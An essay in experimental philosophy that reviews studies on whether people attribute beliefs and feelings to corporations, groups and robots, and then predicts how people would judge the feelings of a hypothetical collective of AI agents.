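A group can show signs of an agent, at least on a screen. In *The Perceived Intentionality of Groups* (1999), Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres repeated Heider and Simmel's study with groups of shapes in place of single ones, and viewers described the groups as having purposes. Vision researchers have found a related effect with darts that move at random but always point at the same target, which makes them seem to hunt it as a pack. Observers also underestimate how many darts there are, which suggests that they see the pack partly as a unit.

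A group can therefore look like an agent, but a corporation has no visible form. This explanation fits well with the finding that participants saw more capacity for feeling after viewing Google in a humanlike form. It doesn't explain why senior executives also saw more, since their companies look no more like agents than other companies do.

Bloom and Veres's result concerns purposes, though, and people ascribe purposes to Acme without seeing it move. The model makes a bolder prediction about the same displays. When a cluster of dots starts to scatter and regroup ahead of a pursuer, viewers should find it more natural to say both that the cluster wants to get away and that it is frightened. If coordinated movement raised only the first rating, the AGENT category would not be prompting people to attribute feelings to groups the way it is supposed to for insects.

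### What reflection blocks

Jimmy, the simple robot, is a harder case for the model than Acme because it shows signs of an agent, responding to instructions and moving in a distinctive way. Sytsma notes that some participants in a later study read that Jimmy also had a monitor showing a face with changing expressions, and they still tended to deny that it felt pain.

In *You, Robot* (2014), Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols reply that people are inclined to ascribe pain to Jimmy but override the inclination. Participants in these studies had time to think, and most would have known the platitude that robots can't feel. This reply is fair, but they also make the stronger claim that the platitude leads people to resist ascribing mental states to robots in general. That claim conflicts with the finding that most people without philosophical training said that Jimmy saw red.

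They suspected that those participants meant only that Jimmy had processed information about colour, and had no other way to say it. So they gave people a list of statements and let them choose all that seemed right: Jimmy detected green, saw green, located the green box, identified the green box, or moved the red box. The last was included to catch people who hadn't read the story. Only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green" for Jimmy, compared with 16 of 28 for Timmy, the human student.

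Sytsma thought the figures for Timmy were the oddest. Timmy is an ordinary person who has just picked out a green box, yet only 57% agreed that he saw green and 50% that he detected it. Something about the list made people less likely to agree, perhaps the contrast between seeing "green" and locating "the green box", or a reluctance to tick both "detected" and "saw" when they seem to mean the same. Four more studies removed these problems one at a time, with blue as the target colour.

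| Version of the list | Participants | Chose "saw" for Jimmy |
|---|---|---|
| original study, "saw green" | 53 | 28% |
| repeated, with "saw blue" | 90 | 42% |
| "saw the blue box" | 100 | slightly over half |
| "saw the blue box" moved to the top | 85 | a larger majority |
| "detected" removed | 127 | about 69% |

The participant counts include people who read about Timmy. The last percentage is calculated from the reported test statistic, which only 44 out of 64 would produce. The rise from 28% to 42% could easily be chance (p = .18, one-tailed), but the rewording produced a significant increase over the original study, and the final figure is well above half. Björnsson and Shepherd call the results ambiguous because the answers for Jimmy hover around 50%, but this is more true of the middle versions than of the last one.

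Encouraging people to reflect also didn't change their minds about whether Jimmy could see. Sytsma describes three earlier studies with Machery. In the first, participants took a short test of how far they override tempting wrong answers, and their scores didn't correlate with their answers about Jimmy. In the second, they took the test before reading about him. In the third, they read the story in hard-to-read print that forced them to slow down. Most participants still said that Jimmy saw blue.

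The AGENCY model explains judgments about groups better if Sytsma is right. A high road that blocked every mental state would stop people from attributing beliefs to corporations. The Acme ratings require a selective high road, like one that lets people attribute seeing but not pain to a robot. Sytsma also thinks the two views are compatible, because the low road inclines people to attribute mental states of all kinds and reflection sorts them afterwards.

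The danger is that the model then fits whatever people say, because the low road can explain why they ascribe pain and blocking by the high road can explain why they deny it. Only quick or indirect measures can test the model, so the robots with eyes matter more here than another questionnaire about Jimmy. *You, Robot* draws on research with machines that people meet in person, including humanoid robots and Roombas, the robot vacuum cleaners.

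### Machines that could have acted differently

Björnsson and Shepherd asked whether agency affects considered judgments about consciousness, not just first inclinations. Their participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person. In one version, its inner workings are deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour, while in the other they can lead to different behaviour. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the humanoid probably has a conscious mental life, with experiences of colour and emotions like joy or fear.

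| Rating | Deterministic | Indeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| consciousness, first experiment | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| consciousness, second experiment | 2.71 | 3.98 |
| consciousness, third experiment | 3.08 | 3.71 |
| acts on beliefs and desires, third experiment | 2.54 | 3.66 |

The second experiment left out the first's mention of conscious decisions, which might have explained the effect. The difference in consciousness ratings was significant each time, though by the third experiment it had shrunk from 1.6 points to 0.6 (p = .039). Varying whether the scientists who built the humanoid could predict and steer its behaviour had no detectable effect on these ratings.

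A statistical comparison of possible causal chains modestly supported the idea that determinism works through judgments about agency, such as whether the humanoid has free will or makes choices. Björnsson and Shepherd acknowledge that participants may have answered all these questions from one general impression. Judgments about feelings could also influence judgments about agency. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall describe consciousness as having an often implicit but essential connection to free will, and people who see it that way may deny freedom to a machine because they think it feels nothing.

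These experiments concern a kind of agency that involves free will, which is much richer than the AGENT category that even an ant can trigger. They support a link between agency and feeling on the high road, which the original model did little to explain. But they don't reproduce the pattern for groups. In the third experiment, determinism lowered the rating for beliefs and desires by 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as it lowered the rating for consciousness. People readily ascribe beliefs to Acme, so they probably don't think it lacks the same thing as a deterministic machine.

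### Seeing the parts

Adleberg uses the model to argue that the way philosophers' thought experiments are written explains the intuitions they produce. Block, for example, explains what the nation of China does by the causal roles of its citizens. Anyone who can explain a system's behaviour by its parts has no need to see it as an AGENT, and so won't have the intuition that it is conscious. Since the same system could be described differently without changing whether it is conscious, Adleberg concludes that such intuitions are poor evidence about minds.

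Experiments on responsibility provide part of the support. In 2007, Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran found that people ascribed less free will and moral responsibility to characters when a story explained their behaviour in terms of neuroscience than when it explained their behaviour in terms of thoughts and plans. Brain scans by Anthony Jack and colleagues provide further support. Thinking about what other people believe or feel increased activity in one network of brain regions and reduced it in another, and solving physics puzzles did the reverse. The paddle that made a moving shape look less alive is a simpler example of the same conflict.

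None of these studies tested whether a mechanistic description makes people less willing to ascribe pain, but some of the evidence about Jimmy and Acme suggests that the effect is limited. Jimmy's story lists Jimmy's parts, yet most people said that Jimmy saw. The stockbroker's story traced Acme's "depression" to the workings of its departments, and ratings were higher with the story than without it. The story also included the stockbroker's definition of depression, which may have raised the ratings and hidden any decrease caused by the mechanistic description.

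The argument also applies better to Block's nation than to an ordinary company, since the sentence "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain" doesn't describe how Acme works. People may think of companies as arrangements of departments anyway, but that should also make them less willing to attribute beliefs and knowledge to companies. Adleberg accepts that the effect extends to understanding in John Searle's Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce good Chinese replies. On this explanation, readers deny that the room understands Chinese because understanding seems to require consciousness. Yet people found it fairly natural to say that Acme "knows that it can never compete with GenCorp".

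Researchers could test the AGENCY model directly by telling the same story about a company in two ways. After a fire destroys one of its factories, Acme abandons its other plans, guards its remaining factories and keeps returning to the loss. One version would describe only what Acme does, and the other would trace each step through the departments and memos that produce it. If seeing the parts suppresses the AGENT category, readers of the second version should be less inclined to say that Acme is distressed, and also less inclined to say that it believes its factory has burned down. If only the distress ratings fell, then describing the mechanism would affect whether people attribute feelings in some way that the AGENCY model doesn't explain.

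## Explanations that look to the group's members

Acme is made up of people with beliefs and feelings of their own, whereas robots, ghosts and flytraps have no parts like that. Member-based accounts start from this difference but disagree about its effect. People may deny feelings to anything made of minds, they may be talking about the staff when they seem to be talking about the company, or they may attribute so much mind to the staff that they attribute little to the company.

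### A ban on minds made of minds

In their third study, Knobe and Prinz considered two reasons why Acme's make-up might lead people to deny it feelings. People might deny feelings to anything physically unlike a human being, or they might follow a narrower rule, such as one against feelings in agents composed of other agents. Participants read about a chair that a powerful sorceress had given a mind. The chair thought and planned, made requests, and complained when people carried them out badly. Sytsma and Machery report that answers to "Can the enchanted chair feel happy or sad?" averaged 5.6 on a 7-point scale, while answers to the same question about Acme averaged 1.8. Since a chair is physically unlike a human being, Knobe and Prinz took the result to favour the narrower rule.

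Sytsma and Machery replied that the chair has an individual mind and behaves as an individual. Since it is magical, readers will probably assume that it can do whatever happy and sad creatures do, but they won't assume this about Acme. The functional-role account can therefore explain the gap without any rule about parts. The story also tells readers that the chair has a mind, and someone who has accepted that a chair can think and complain has little reason to deny that it can feel sad.

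A fairer comparison would use an enchanted corporation. If a sorceress gave Acme a mind, and it started making requests and complaining about the service, it would differ from the chair in almost nothing except being made of people. A low happiness rating would then be good evidence of a ban. A rating near the chair's 5.6 would suggest that Acme's original score was low because it had not been enchanted.

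In the 1960s Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, included a similar ban in his theory of what pain is. He held that nothing can feel pain if it divides into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires. He wanted to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block objected with a story about a region of space where tiny creatures pilot ships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A human visitor eats and breathes this matter until it has replaced every particle in their body. Block thought the visitor would go on feeling things as before. If most people agree, they don't follow a strict ban, but they might follow a looser one that covers only parts as large and conspicuous as employees.

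If people deny feelings to Acme because it is composed of other agents, the explanation must also account for why they still attribute beliefs to it, since its composition is the same in both cases. They may do so because they know how to combine opinions but not sensations. A board can turn nine opinions into one decision by voting, but there is no similar procedure for combining nine headaches. This would explain why people also attribute decisions and plans to groups, but it remains a guess about how they think.

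In a comment on *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, a reader named Jason suggested another way to look for the ban. A brain is also a vast group, made of neurons. If people read a detailed explanation of how neurons work and still said that a brain can feel and a corporation can't, they might be objecting to the fact that employees have thoughts and neurons don't. On that view, the members' minds "crowd out" any mind the group might have. But brains and corporations differ in many other ways, so this comparison would have the same weakness as the one between Acme and the chair.

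### When "the company" means its people

Phelan and colleagues argue that researchers have misunderstood what participants were rating. A sentence about a group can describe its members or the group itself. "The fraternity is hungry" normally means that its members are hungry, which is called a distributive reading, while "The fraternity is 90 years old" describes the fraternity itself. The Acme ratings show a split between thinking groups and feeling individuals only if participants took the sentences to describe the group itself. Phelan and colleagues argue that people generally take sentences about a group's mental states to describe its members.

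Their evidence comes from a task in which participants replaced a group's name with a pronoun. Someone who thinks of a company as a single thing should choose "it", and someone who thinks of the people in it should choose "they". According to Reuter, participants were more likely to choose "they" for mental states, and it made no difference whether the state was intentional, like a belief, or phenomenal, like a feeling. The second result matters more to the argument, because if people had credited beliefs to the company but feelings only to its staff, "it" should have been more common in the sentences about beliefs.

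A plural pronoun, however, may reflect a habit of speech more than a view about who has the belief. Many English speakers say "they" about a shop that has raised its prices without thinking of anyone in particular, and in British English a plural verb is ordinary after the name of a team or a firm.

The distributive reading must also explain the original gap, since employees have feelings as well as beliefs. The best answer is that the members have to share the state, and share it because they are members. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, describe earlier research in which people tended to agree that the fraternity Sigma Chi "got drunk" if each member got drunk in his role as a member.

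This condition fits the Acme ratings better than one might expect. A marketing department could easily share an urge to pursue internet advertising, and a whole workforce could be overjoyed by a good year. It is much harder to see why all of Acme's employees would be in excruciating pain at once, or would all imagine a purple square as part of their jobs. Of the phenomenal states, the Pittsburgh students rated the urge and the joy highest. The condition would also explain why adding context helps groups more than individuals, since "about the court's recent ruling" gives the staff something to be upset about together.

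The functional-role account predicts much the same order, because most of the states that employees share through their work also affect what the company does. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers could describe a feeling that everyone at a firm shares because of the firm but that has no effect on its business. For example, all the employees might be quietly sad about the closure of the company choir, while the firm carries on exactly as before. The sentence "the company is sad about the choir" should then sound natural on the distributive reading but odd on the functional-role account, unless people also take it to be about the staff.

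### Intentions that no member has

If people always mean the members, they should never ascribe a state to a group while denying it to everyone in the group. Jenkins and colleagues tested this with 116 students and faculty at Yale, who each read eight short stories. In one, a community association is choosing music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, a large organisation builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part of the project.

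Some participants judged whether the group had a mental state, such as preferring classic rock or knowing how to build a shuttle. Others judged whether any member had it, or whether each member did. In the four stories of this kind, participants agreed significantly more strongly that the group had the state than that its members did, and their average answer about the group was clearly above the midpoint of the scale.

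In four other stories, the result was reversed, and people agreed less that the group had the state than that its members did. In one, the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty also form a historical society with exactly the same membership. So even a goal that every member shares doesn't automatically become the group's goal. A simple distributive reading can't explain either result, though a reading on which members must have the state *as members* can explain the historical society case.

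Jenkins and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups. Areas that usually respond when people think about someone's mind responded to both, with no detectable difference. This fits the idea that people treat a group as having a mind of its own, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may have been thinking partly about the members. With about 20 participants, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

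In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) approached the question through Knobe's 2003 finding that people call a side effect intentional much more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person responsible didn't care about it either way. They replaced the person with a company's board, which approves a profitable programme that will also either harm or help the environment. Participants rated from 0 to 8 how far they agreed that the side effect was intentional.

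| Version of the story | Participants | Harm was intentional | Help was intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| the board declares that it doesn't care | 65 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| every member personally opposed the programme | 102 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| the chairman announces the decision | 103 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| the story is about ACME Inc. and mentions no members | 206 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

The second version is the most important because every member of the board tried to stop the programme. About three quarters of the participants who read about harm still said that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. If they had been thinking only of the members' personal wishes, they should have said that the harm was unintentional.

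Participants may have thought, however, that the members voted for the programme in their official role while disliking it privately. To check, Michael and Szigeti gave 411 people a version with three named board members, whose personal views had no influence on the decision. Some participants read that the members personally supported the programme, and others that they opposed it. Opposition lowered the average rating for the members' own intentions from 6.0 to 5.1, but the rating for the board's intention only from 6.0 to 5.6.

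The members' rating of 5.1 is still above the midpoint, so many participants ascribed an intention to people who had fought the decision. The story therefore didn't really create a board with an intention that its members lacked. When Michael and Szigeti adjusted statistically for what participants thought about the members, the difference between harm and help remained significant for the board, but it explained only about 4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, down from about 19%. Judgments about the board evidently overlap heavily with judgments about its members, even if they aren't the same. The stories from Yale are stronger evidence because participants' judgments about the group clearly differed from their judgments about its members.

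Neither project asked about feelings, but Phelan and colleagues' case against the split depends on people ascribing thoughts and feelings in the same way. If people sometimes ascribe an intention to the company itself but ascribe sadness only to its staff, the split is real, and the pronoun task was not sensitive enough to detect it.

The Yale design could settle this if its stories were about emotions. Suppose a museum's trustees vote to publish an apology for selling a painting. Some want to please donors and others want to avoid a lawsuit, but none privately regrets the sale. People might well agree that the museum regrets the sale, since it has apologised. If they also agreed that the museum feels sad about it, they would be ascribing a feeling to a group without ascribing it to any of its members. If they accepted the regret but not the sadness, the distributive reading would be right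 about feelings but wrong about attitudes such as regret.

### Is there only so much mind to go round?

The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported in 2012 that the more of a mind people see in a group, the less of one they see in its members. In their first study, 24 people rated 20 groups, including McDonald's, the New York Yankees, the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users. They rated how much each group had a mind of its own, how much its average member did, and how cohesive the group was. Across the 20 groups, ratings of the group's mind and the members' minds were negatively correlated (r = −.60). A second study, with 18 people and 20 other groups, found a correlation of −.71.

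These correlations may only reflect cohesion. More cohesive groups scored much higher on group mind (r = .87 and .91 in the two studies) and lower on members' minds (r = −.78 and −.74). The partial correlation estimates how strongly the two mind ratings would go together among equally cohesive groups. If g stands for the group's mind, m for the members' minds and c for cohesion, then:

> r(g, m given c) = (r_gm − r_gc × r_mc) / √((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_mc²))

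Calculated from the published figures with cohesion held constant, the correlation between the mind people credit to a group and the mind they credit to its members is about .25 in the first study and −.13 in the second. With only 20 groups, neither is distinguishable from zero. So after this adjustment, the two studies provide no sign that people credit members with less mind when they credit the group with more. The adjustment may overcorrect, though, since people may call a group cohesive because they see it as having one mind.

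Waytz and Young then varied cohesion directly. Sixty-two people read about student clubs, some close-knit and some not. For example, one version of the drama club had only final-year students from Ypsilanti, Michigan, who lived in the same house, while the other had members from cities around the world who lived all over town. In another study, 25 people watched animated fish that either swam together or moved about separately. The table gives the average ratings of mind on a scale from 1 to 7.

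| Group | Mind of the group | Mind of the average member |
|---|---|---|
| close-knit clubs | 4.48 | 5.43 |
| loose-knit clubs | 3.15 | 6.05 |
| fish moving together | 4.72 | 2.52 |
| fish moving separately | 3.36 | 5.16 |

Waytz and Young offered several explanations. Cohesion could have two separate effects, because members who act as one suggest a single mind, while members who act differently suggest many. People might also have a limited amount of mind to ascribe, or they might stop looking for minds once they have found one that explains what happened. The ratings don't look like a fixed total, because the groups' gains didn't match their members' losses. The close-knit clubs gained 1.3 points while their members lost 0.6, and the coordinated fish gained 1.4 points as a group while the average fish lost 2.6.

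The trade-off could explain the reluctance about Acme only if it applied to feelings, with people ascribing so much joy and pain to the employees that they ascribed little to the firm. But Waytz and Young had described having a mind as being able to make plans, have intentions and think for oneself, so their participants weren't rating feelings. *Lost in the crowd* (Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues, 2013) also suggests that people ascribe less mind to someone they see as part of a tight-knit group, but it combined beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence into one score, so its results don't isolate feelings.

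In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave 117 students in the Tokyo area descriptions of a university club and a food manufacturer. Half the students read that the members of both groups worked closely together and met often, while the other half read that they mostly kept to themselves. The students rated each group, and then its individual members, on 22 mental capacities.

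| What the students rated | Effect of a close-knit group on the group's rating | Effect on the members' rating |
|---|---|---|
| agency (planning and acting) | higher | lower for the club, perhaps slightly lower for the company (p = .068) |
| experience (feeling) | higher | no detectable change |

The trade-off appeared for agency (clearly for the club, weakly for the company) but not for experience. The students attributed more feeling to close-knit groups but no less to the people in them. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that people look for an agent to explain an action, and one agent is usually enough. But a single event can hurt many victims, so someone who thinks a recession has made a company suffer has no reason to think its workers are suffering less.

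This counts against the trade-off as an explanation of Acme's low ratings, and against the idea that members' feelings crowd out the group's. Both predict that people will be reluctant to attribute feelings to a group whose members have them, but the students gave the group a higher score for experience while rating its members as high as before. A strict ban doesn't explain the result either, because the members still have minds when they cooperate. Even so, close-knit groups averaged only about 3 on a 5-point scale for experience, well below their own members, so the students only partly accepted that a group has feelings.

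The distributive reading explains these results more easily. People who work closely together are more likely to be pleased or upset about the same things, which makes "the club is happy" a better summary of how its members feel. The students rated the group and the members separately, but they could still have judged the group by imagining how its members would feel together. They were all in Japan, and the gap between groups and individuals was smaller in Hong Kong than in the United States, so American participants might be less willing to attribute feelings to a close-knit company.

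A related finding also counts against crowding out. Tanibe and colleagues report that in 2018 Tang and Gray found that people ascribe experience to an organisation when its chief executive represents it. Making one member's mind more prominent therefore seems to make people more willing to ascribe experience to the organisation, whereas on a crowding-out view it should make them less willing. The chief executive may give the company a face and a body, as the embodiment account would suggest, or people may simply be ascribing the chief executive's own feelings. *The paradox of group mind* proposes that "people in a group" may seem to have much more mind than "a group of people". If so, people's answers would depend on whether a question draws attention to the individuals or to the whole.

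### Members without minds

These explanations make opposite predictions about a group whose members have no minds. In one version of the story, the sorceress who enchanted the chair also enchants a set of twelve dining chairs. No single chair can think or feel, but together they plan, make requests, and complain when nobody polishes them. In another version, each chair also has a mind of its own, and the set behaves in exactly the same way.

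| Explanation | "The dining set feels sad", if no chair has a mind | The same sentence, if each chair has a mind |
|---|---|---|
| ban on minds made of minds | nothing about the parts rules it out | ruled out |
| trade-off that covers feelings | the chairs take no share of the feeling | the chairs take some or all of it |
| distributive reading | nobody for the sentence to be about | natural if the chairs are sad together |

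The ban and the trade-off both predict higher ratings for the set whose chairs have no minds. Those ratings could still be low, because people may also want the right behaviour, a body or a face. Nobody thinks an ordinary dining set is sad, even though its parts have no minds either. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the chairs faint minds in one story and vivid ones in another. A ban should lower the set's rating equally in both stories, whereas a trade-off should lower it more when the chairs feel more.

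The distributive reading predicts the reverse, with higher ratings when each chair has a mind and is sad along with the others. If the chairs have no minds, they have no feelings for the sentence to describe, so people would have to reject it or start thinking of the set as a single thing. The same goes for "the dining set believes that it needs polishing", because Phelan and colleagues hold that people generally understand thoughts and feelings in the same way. If people accepted the belief but rejected the sadness even when no chair had a mind, neither the members' minds nor reading the sentences as being about the members could explain the difference.

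## What each explanation predicts for AI collectives without a body

Engineers can already build a collective of AI agents that plans and reports back as a whole, whereas an enchanted dining set is only hypothetical.

In September 2026, one such collective settled a famous problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once in a single group, running code and sending one another messages. About 88 hours after the first agents started, and after 2.7 million messages, they had a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Staff steered the work from outside by moving agents over from other problems and passing useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the group "had found" the breakdown, crediting it with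 a discovery much as a business article might credit a firm.

### One collective in four versions

Suppose participants read about a fictional collective called Lodestar, whose 10,000 agents have spent a month making a map of a coastline. The map has a serious error. Participants rate how natural the sentences "Lodestar is distressed that the map is wrong" and "Lodestar believes that the map is wrong" sound. Both sentences specify what the mental state is about, and neither uses the word "feeling" or a pronoun that might refer to the agents.

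The error is always the same, but Lodestar comes in four versions:

- (a) The agents run on servers and only send back finished maps.
- (b) The same agents share a state that registers the error, halts work across the collective and makes the agents change their plans.
- (c) The agents of (a) deal with the public through one face on a screen, which answers people in a single voice.
- (d) The agents of (a) steer a swarm of drones that moves as one.

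The table gives the distress rating each account predicts, the reason for it, and the other assumptions the prediction depends on.

| Version | Functional-role account | Embodiment account | AGENCY model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) finished maps only | Low. Nothing in the story does what distress does. *Assumes* readers don't fill in the missing role themselves. | Low. Lodestar has no body. *Assumes* racks of servers don't count as one. | Low. There is no face, motion or exchange. *Assumes* people deny feelings by default when they reflect. |
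| (b) shared failure state | Higher than (a). The state interrupts work and redirects it. *Assumes* an abstract role is enough, without tears or lost sleep. | Same as (a). The state adds no body. *Assumes* readers don't start to picture one. | Same as (a). The state has no outward sign. *Assumes* that reading about changed plans isn't itself a cue. |
| (c) one voice and face | About the same as (a). A face could show distress, but the story adds no distress for it to show. *Assumes* readers don't infer a hidden state from the face. | Higher only if a humanlike look is what counts. *Assumes* a face on a screen supplies that look. | Much higher than (a). The face and the replies are both cues. *Assumes* people apply AGENT to Lodestar and not to a mere spokesperson, and that reflection doesn't block the result. |
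| (d) drone swarm | Same as (a). Steering drones does nothing that distress does. *Assumes* the motion doesn't look like fleeing or self-protection. | Higher only if a body of its own is what counts. *Assumes* people see one body instead of many drones, and take it to be Lodestar's. | Higher than (a). The motion seems to come from the swarm itself. *Assumes* people watch the swarm and see it as a unit. |

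These predictions are untested, since no published study appears to have asked people about the feelings of a group of AI agents.

Version (b) separates the accounts best, because only the functional-role account predicts that the shared state will raise the distress rating. The rise needn't be large, since ratings reached only the midpoint of the scale when the stockbroker's story described Acme as having a similar state.

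The face and the swarm each change more than one thing. A face on a screen is both a cue and part of a humanlike look, while a flying swarm moves and may also count as a single body. If the swarm did raise the distress rating, showing other participants the same drones parked in formation on a beach would help separate the effects of movement and body, because the drones would form as much of a body as before but would no longer move. The AGENCY model predicts that the rating would fall back, while the own-body version of the embodiment account predicts that it would stay up.

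"Lodestar believes that the map is wrong" should sound fairly natural in all four versions. Under the AGENCY model, that judgment must come from slow reflection in version (a), as it does for Acme, but the cues in (c) and (d) should make people more willing to accept both sentences.

### Chatbots, robots and a corporation

Studies of single AI systems show which features make people more willing to attribute feelings to a machine, though they can't confirm predictions about a collective. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The experience score averaged two ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much the thing could experience "physical or emotional" pain and pleasure. The agency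 score averaged ratings for planning and self-control.

An adult human scored 96.93 on experience, and a plate scored 3.64. The AI systems ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum, to 16.87 for a robot puppy called Jennie.

| Thing rated | What the description mentioned | Experience score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | conversation in text | no detectable difference from a rock |
| AgentGPT | carries out tasks by itself, splitting them into subtasks | no detectable difference from ChatGPT |
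| Spot | four-legged robot that finds its own way around | no detectable difference from ChatGPT |
| self-driving Tesla | controls its speed and changes lanes | no detectable difference from ChatGPT |
| Wysa | penguin-like virtual body, empathic conversation | no detectable difference from ChatGPT |
| Replika | humanlike virtual body, empathic conversation | slightly above ChatGPT |
| Sophia | humanoid robot with gestures and facial expressions | slightly above ChatGPT |
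| Jennie | responds to touch with movements, expressions and sounds | moderately above ChatGPT |
| corporation | owns assets, incurs debts, sells stock | slightly above Jennie |

AgentGPT is the closest match for version (a). Its agency score didn't differ detectably from a chicken's, but its experience score was similar to a rock's. This is the same as the Acme pattern, and it is consistent with all three accounts in the prediction table.

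Spot and the Tesla have bodies and move around, but neither scored higher on experience than a chatbot. This result is consistent with an embodiment account on which a body is necessary but not sufficient, though it suggests that giving Lodestar a body alone would do little to make people attribute experience to it. The result may not count against the AGENCY model, because participants saw a still photograph and so had no motion to react to.

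Jennie's score is harder to interpret because the puppy combines nearly all the features that might lead people to attribute feelings to it. It looks like an animal, has a face, responds to people, and its whole purpose is to behave as if it had feelings. It also had the lowest agency score of the 14 AI systems, 21.85. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest, 39.42, but scored far below Jennie on experience. So if people do judge feelings by function, they don't judge them by general competence. If Lodestar made better maps, people would not think it any more likely to be distressed by a bad one.

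The embodiment account and the AGENCY model have the most trouble explaining the result for the corporation. It has no face, motion or body of its own, yet people rated it slightly more capable of feeling pain and pleasure than Jennie, a robot puppy that whimpers. The distributive reading explains this easily, since a corporation contains people who can suffer and Jennie doesn't. The functional-role account can also explain it if participants were thinking of how firms react to losses.

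### Changing what a machine can do

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) varied what they told people about a single machine, an invented assistant called Corion that did calculations, solved problems and searched for information. In the first of four experiments, 254 US adults read either that Corion set its own goals and could turn itself on at any time, or that it could do neither. Neither group was told whether Corion felt anything, but those who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations.

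This result favours the functional-role account, because the story changed what Corion did without giving it a body. It also gives some support to the AGENCY model, since a machine that turns itself on sounds like something that causes its own actions. The size of the effect is a little misleading, because the sentience scale combined feeling pain with perceiving through the senses. In the example participants read, the autonomous Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, so some of the 30 points may reflect the reasonable inference that it could sense temperature.

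In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, participants also read whether Corion was sentient. Autonomy then accounted for only about 2% of the variation in perceived sentience that the other factors left unexplained, while the description of sentience accounted for 74% and 62%. People seem to treat autonomy as a clue to feelings when they lack better evidence, and to disregard it once they are told whether something is sentient. This supports the weaker claim that people take a feeling's role as evidence of the feeling.

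*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Among the researchers, no capability on the list got a majority. The public's answers also favour the functional-role account, because they tie having experiences to being able to do certain work. But they reveal a weakness in the prediction for version (a). If Lodestar counselled the bereaved instead of mapping coastlines, readers who saw only its finished work might assume there were feelings behind it.

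The strongest recent evidence for the embodiment account comes from *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which reports five experiments with 3,455 participants. Participants imagined future systems that nobody could tell from humans by their behaviour, appearance or functionality, yet on average rated them only about as conscious as an ant. This counts against analytic functionalism, which predicts that matching functions should be enough for people to attribute consciousness. Ratings rose when the system had a physical body, as the embodiment account predicts. They also rose when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, which fits a functional-role account on which people care about inner organisation.

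The largest increase came when a human gradually turned into the AI while keeping their memories. Neither the functional-role account nor the embodiment account predicts that a thing's history would matter so much, though this result fits people's willingness to ascribe anger to ghosts. None of the four Lodestars has a human past.

In those experiments, many participants gave the most advanced systems very low ratings and others gave them very high ones, a split that the averages hide. Ratings of Lodestar could split the same way. A mean of 4 for distress might come from hesitant participants or from two groups that disagree completely, and the explanations would have to be defended differently in each case.

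### Whether the agents have minds

Most people doubt that any present AI system feels anything. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public put the chance that some AI already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationally representative US survey in which 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought at least some existing AI was. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of the practitioners and the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that people are increasingly ready to see AI as conscious but still rate it far below living things.

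A typical reader will therefore assume that each of Lodestar's agents can plan to some extent but feels next to nothing. For Acme, the distributive reading has to explain why people attribute the employees' beliefs to the firm more readily than their feelings. It doesn't have to explain this for Lodestar, because if the agents can have something like beliefs but no feelings, "Lodestar believes that the map is wrong" can describe them but "Lodestar is distressed" can't. People would give an AI collective the same pattern of ratings as a corporation, but for a different reason.

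The ban on minds made of minds makes a less definite prediction, because nobody has specified what kind of mind the parts must have for it to apply. If the parts only have to think, the ban covers both Lodestar and Acme. If they have to be able to feel, as in Putnam's version, most readers should not take the ban to rule out feelings in Lodestar, and an AI collective should score higher on distress than a corporation with the same organisation. The trade-off also predicts a higher score for the AI collective, if it applies to feelings at all. The distributive reading predicts a lower score, because the corporation has members who can be distressed.

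Researchers could easily run that comparison by describing Lodestar once with 10,000 AI agents and once with 10,000 surveyors. But surveyors also have bodies and faces, so a higher score for the human organisation wouldn't prove that the surveyors' feelings caused it.

Shifts in public opinion may also help test these explanations. In the 2024 survey, the median public estimate was a 30% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. If more people come to believe that individual agents feel, the distributive reading predicts that they will find it more natural to ascribe feelings to collectives, while the ban predicts that they will find it less natural. But those people would also have become more willing to see feelings in machines generally, so a rise would be weaker evidence for the distributive reading than a fall would be for the ban.

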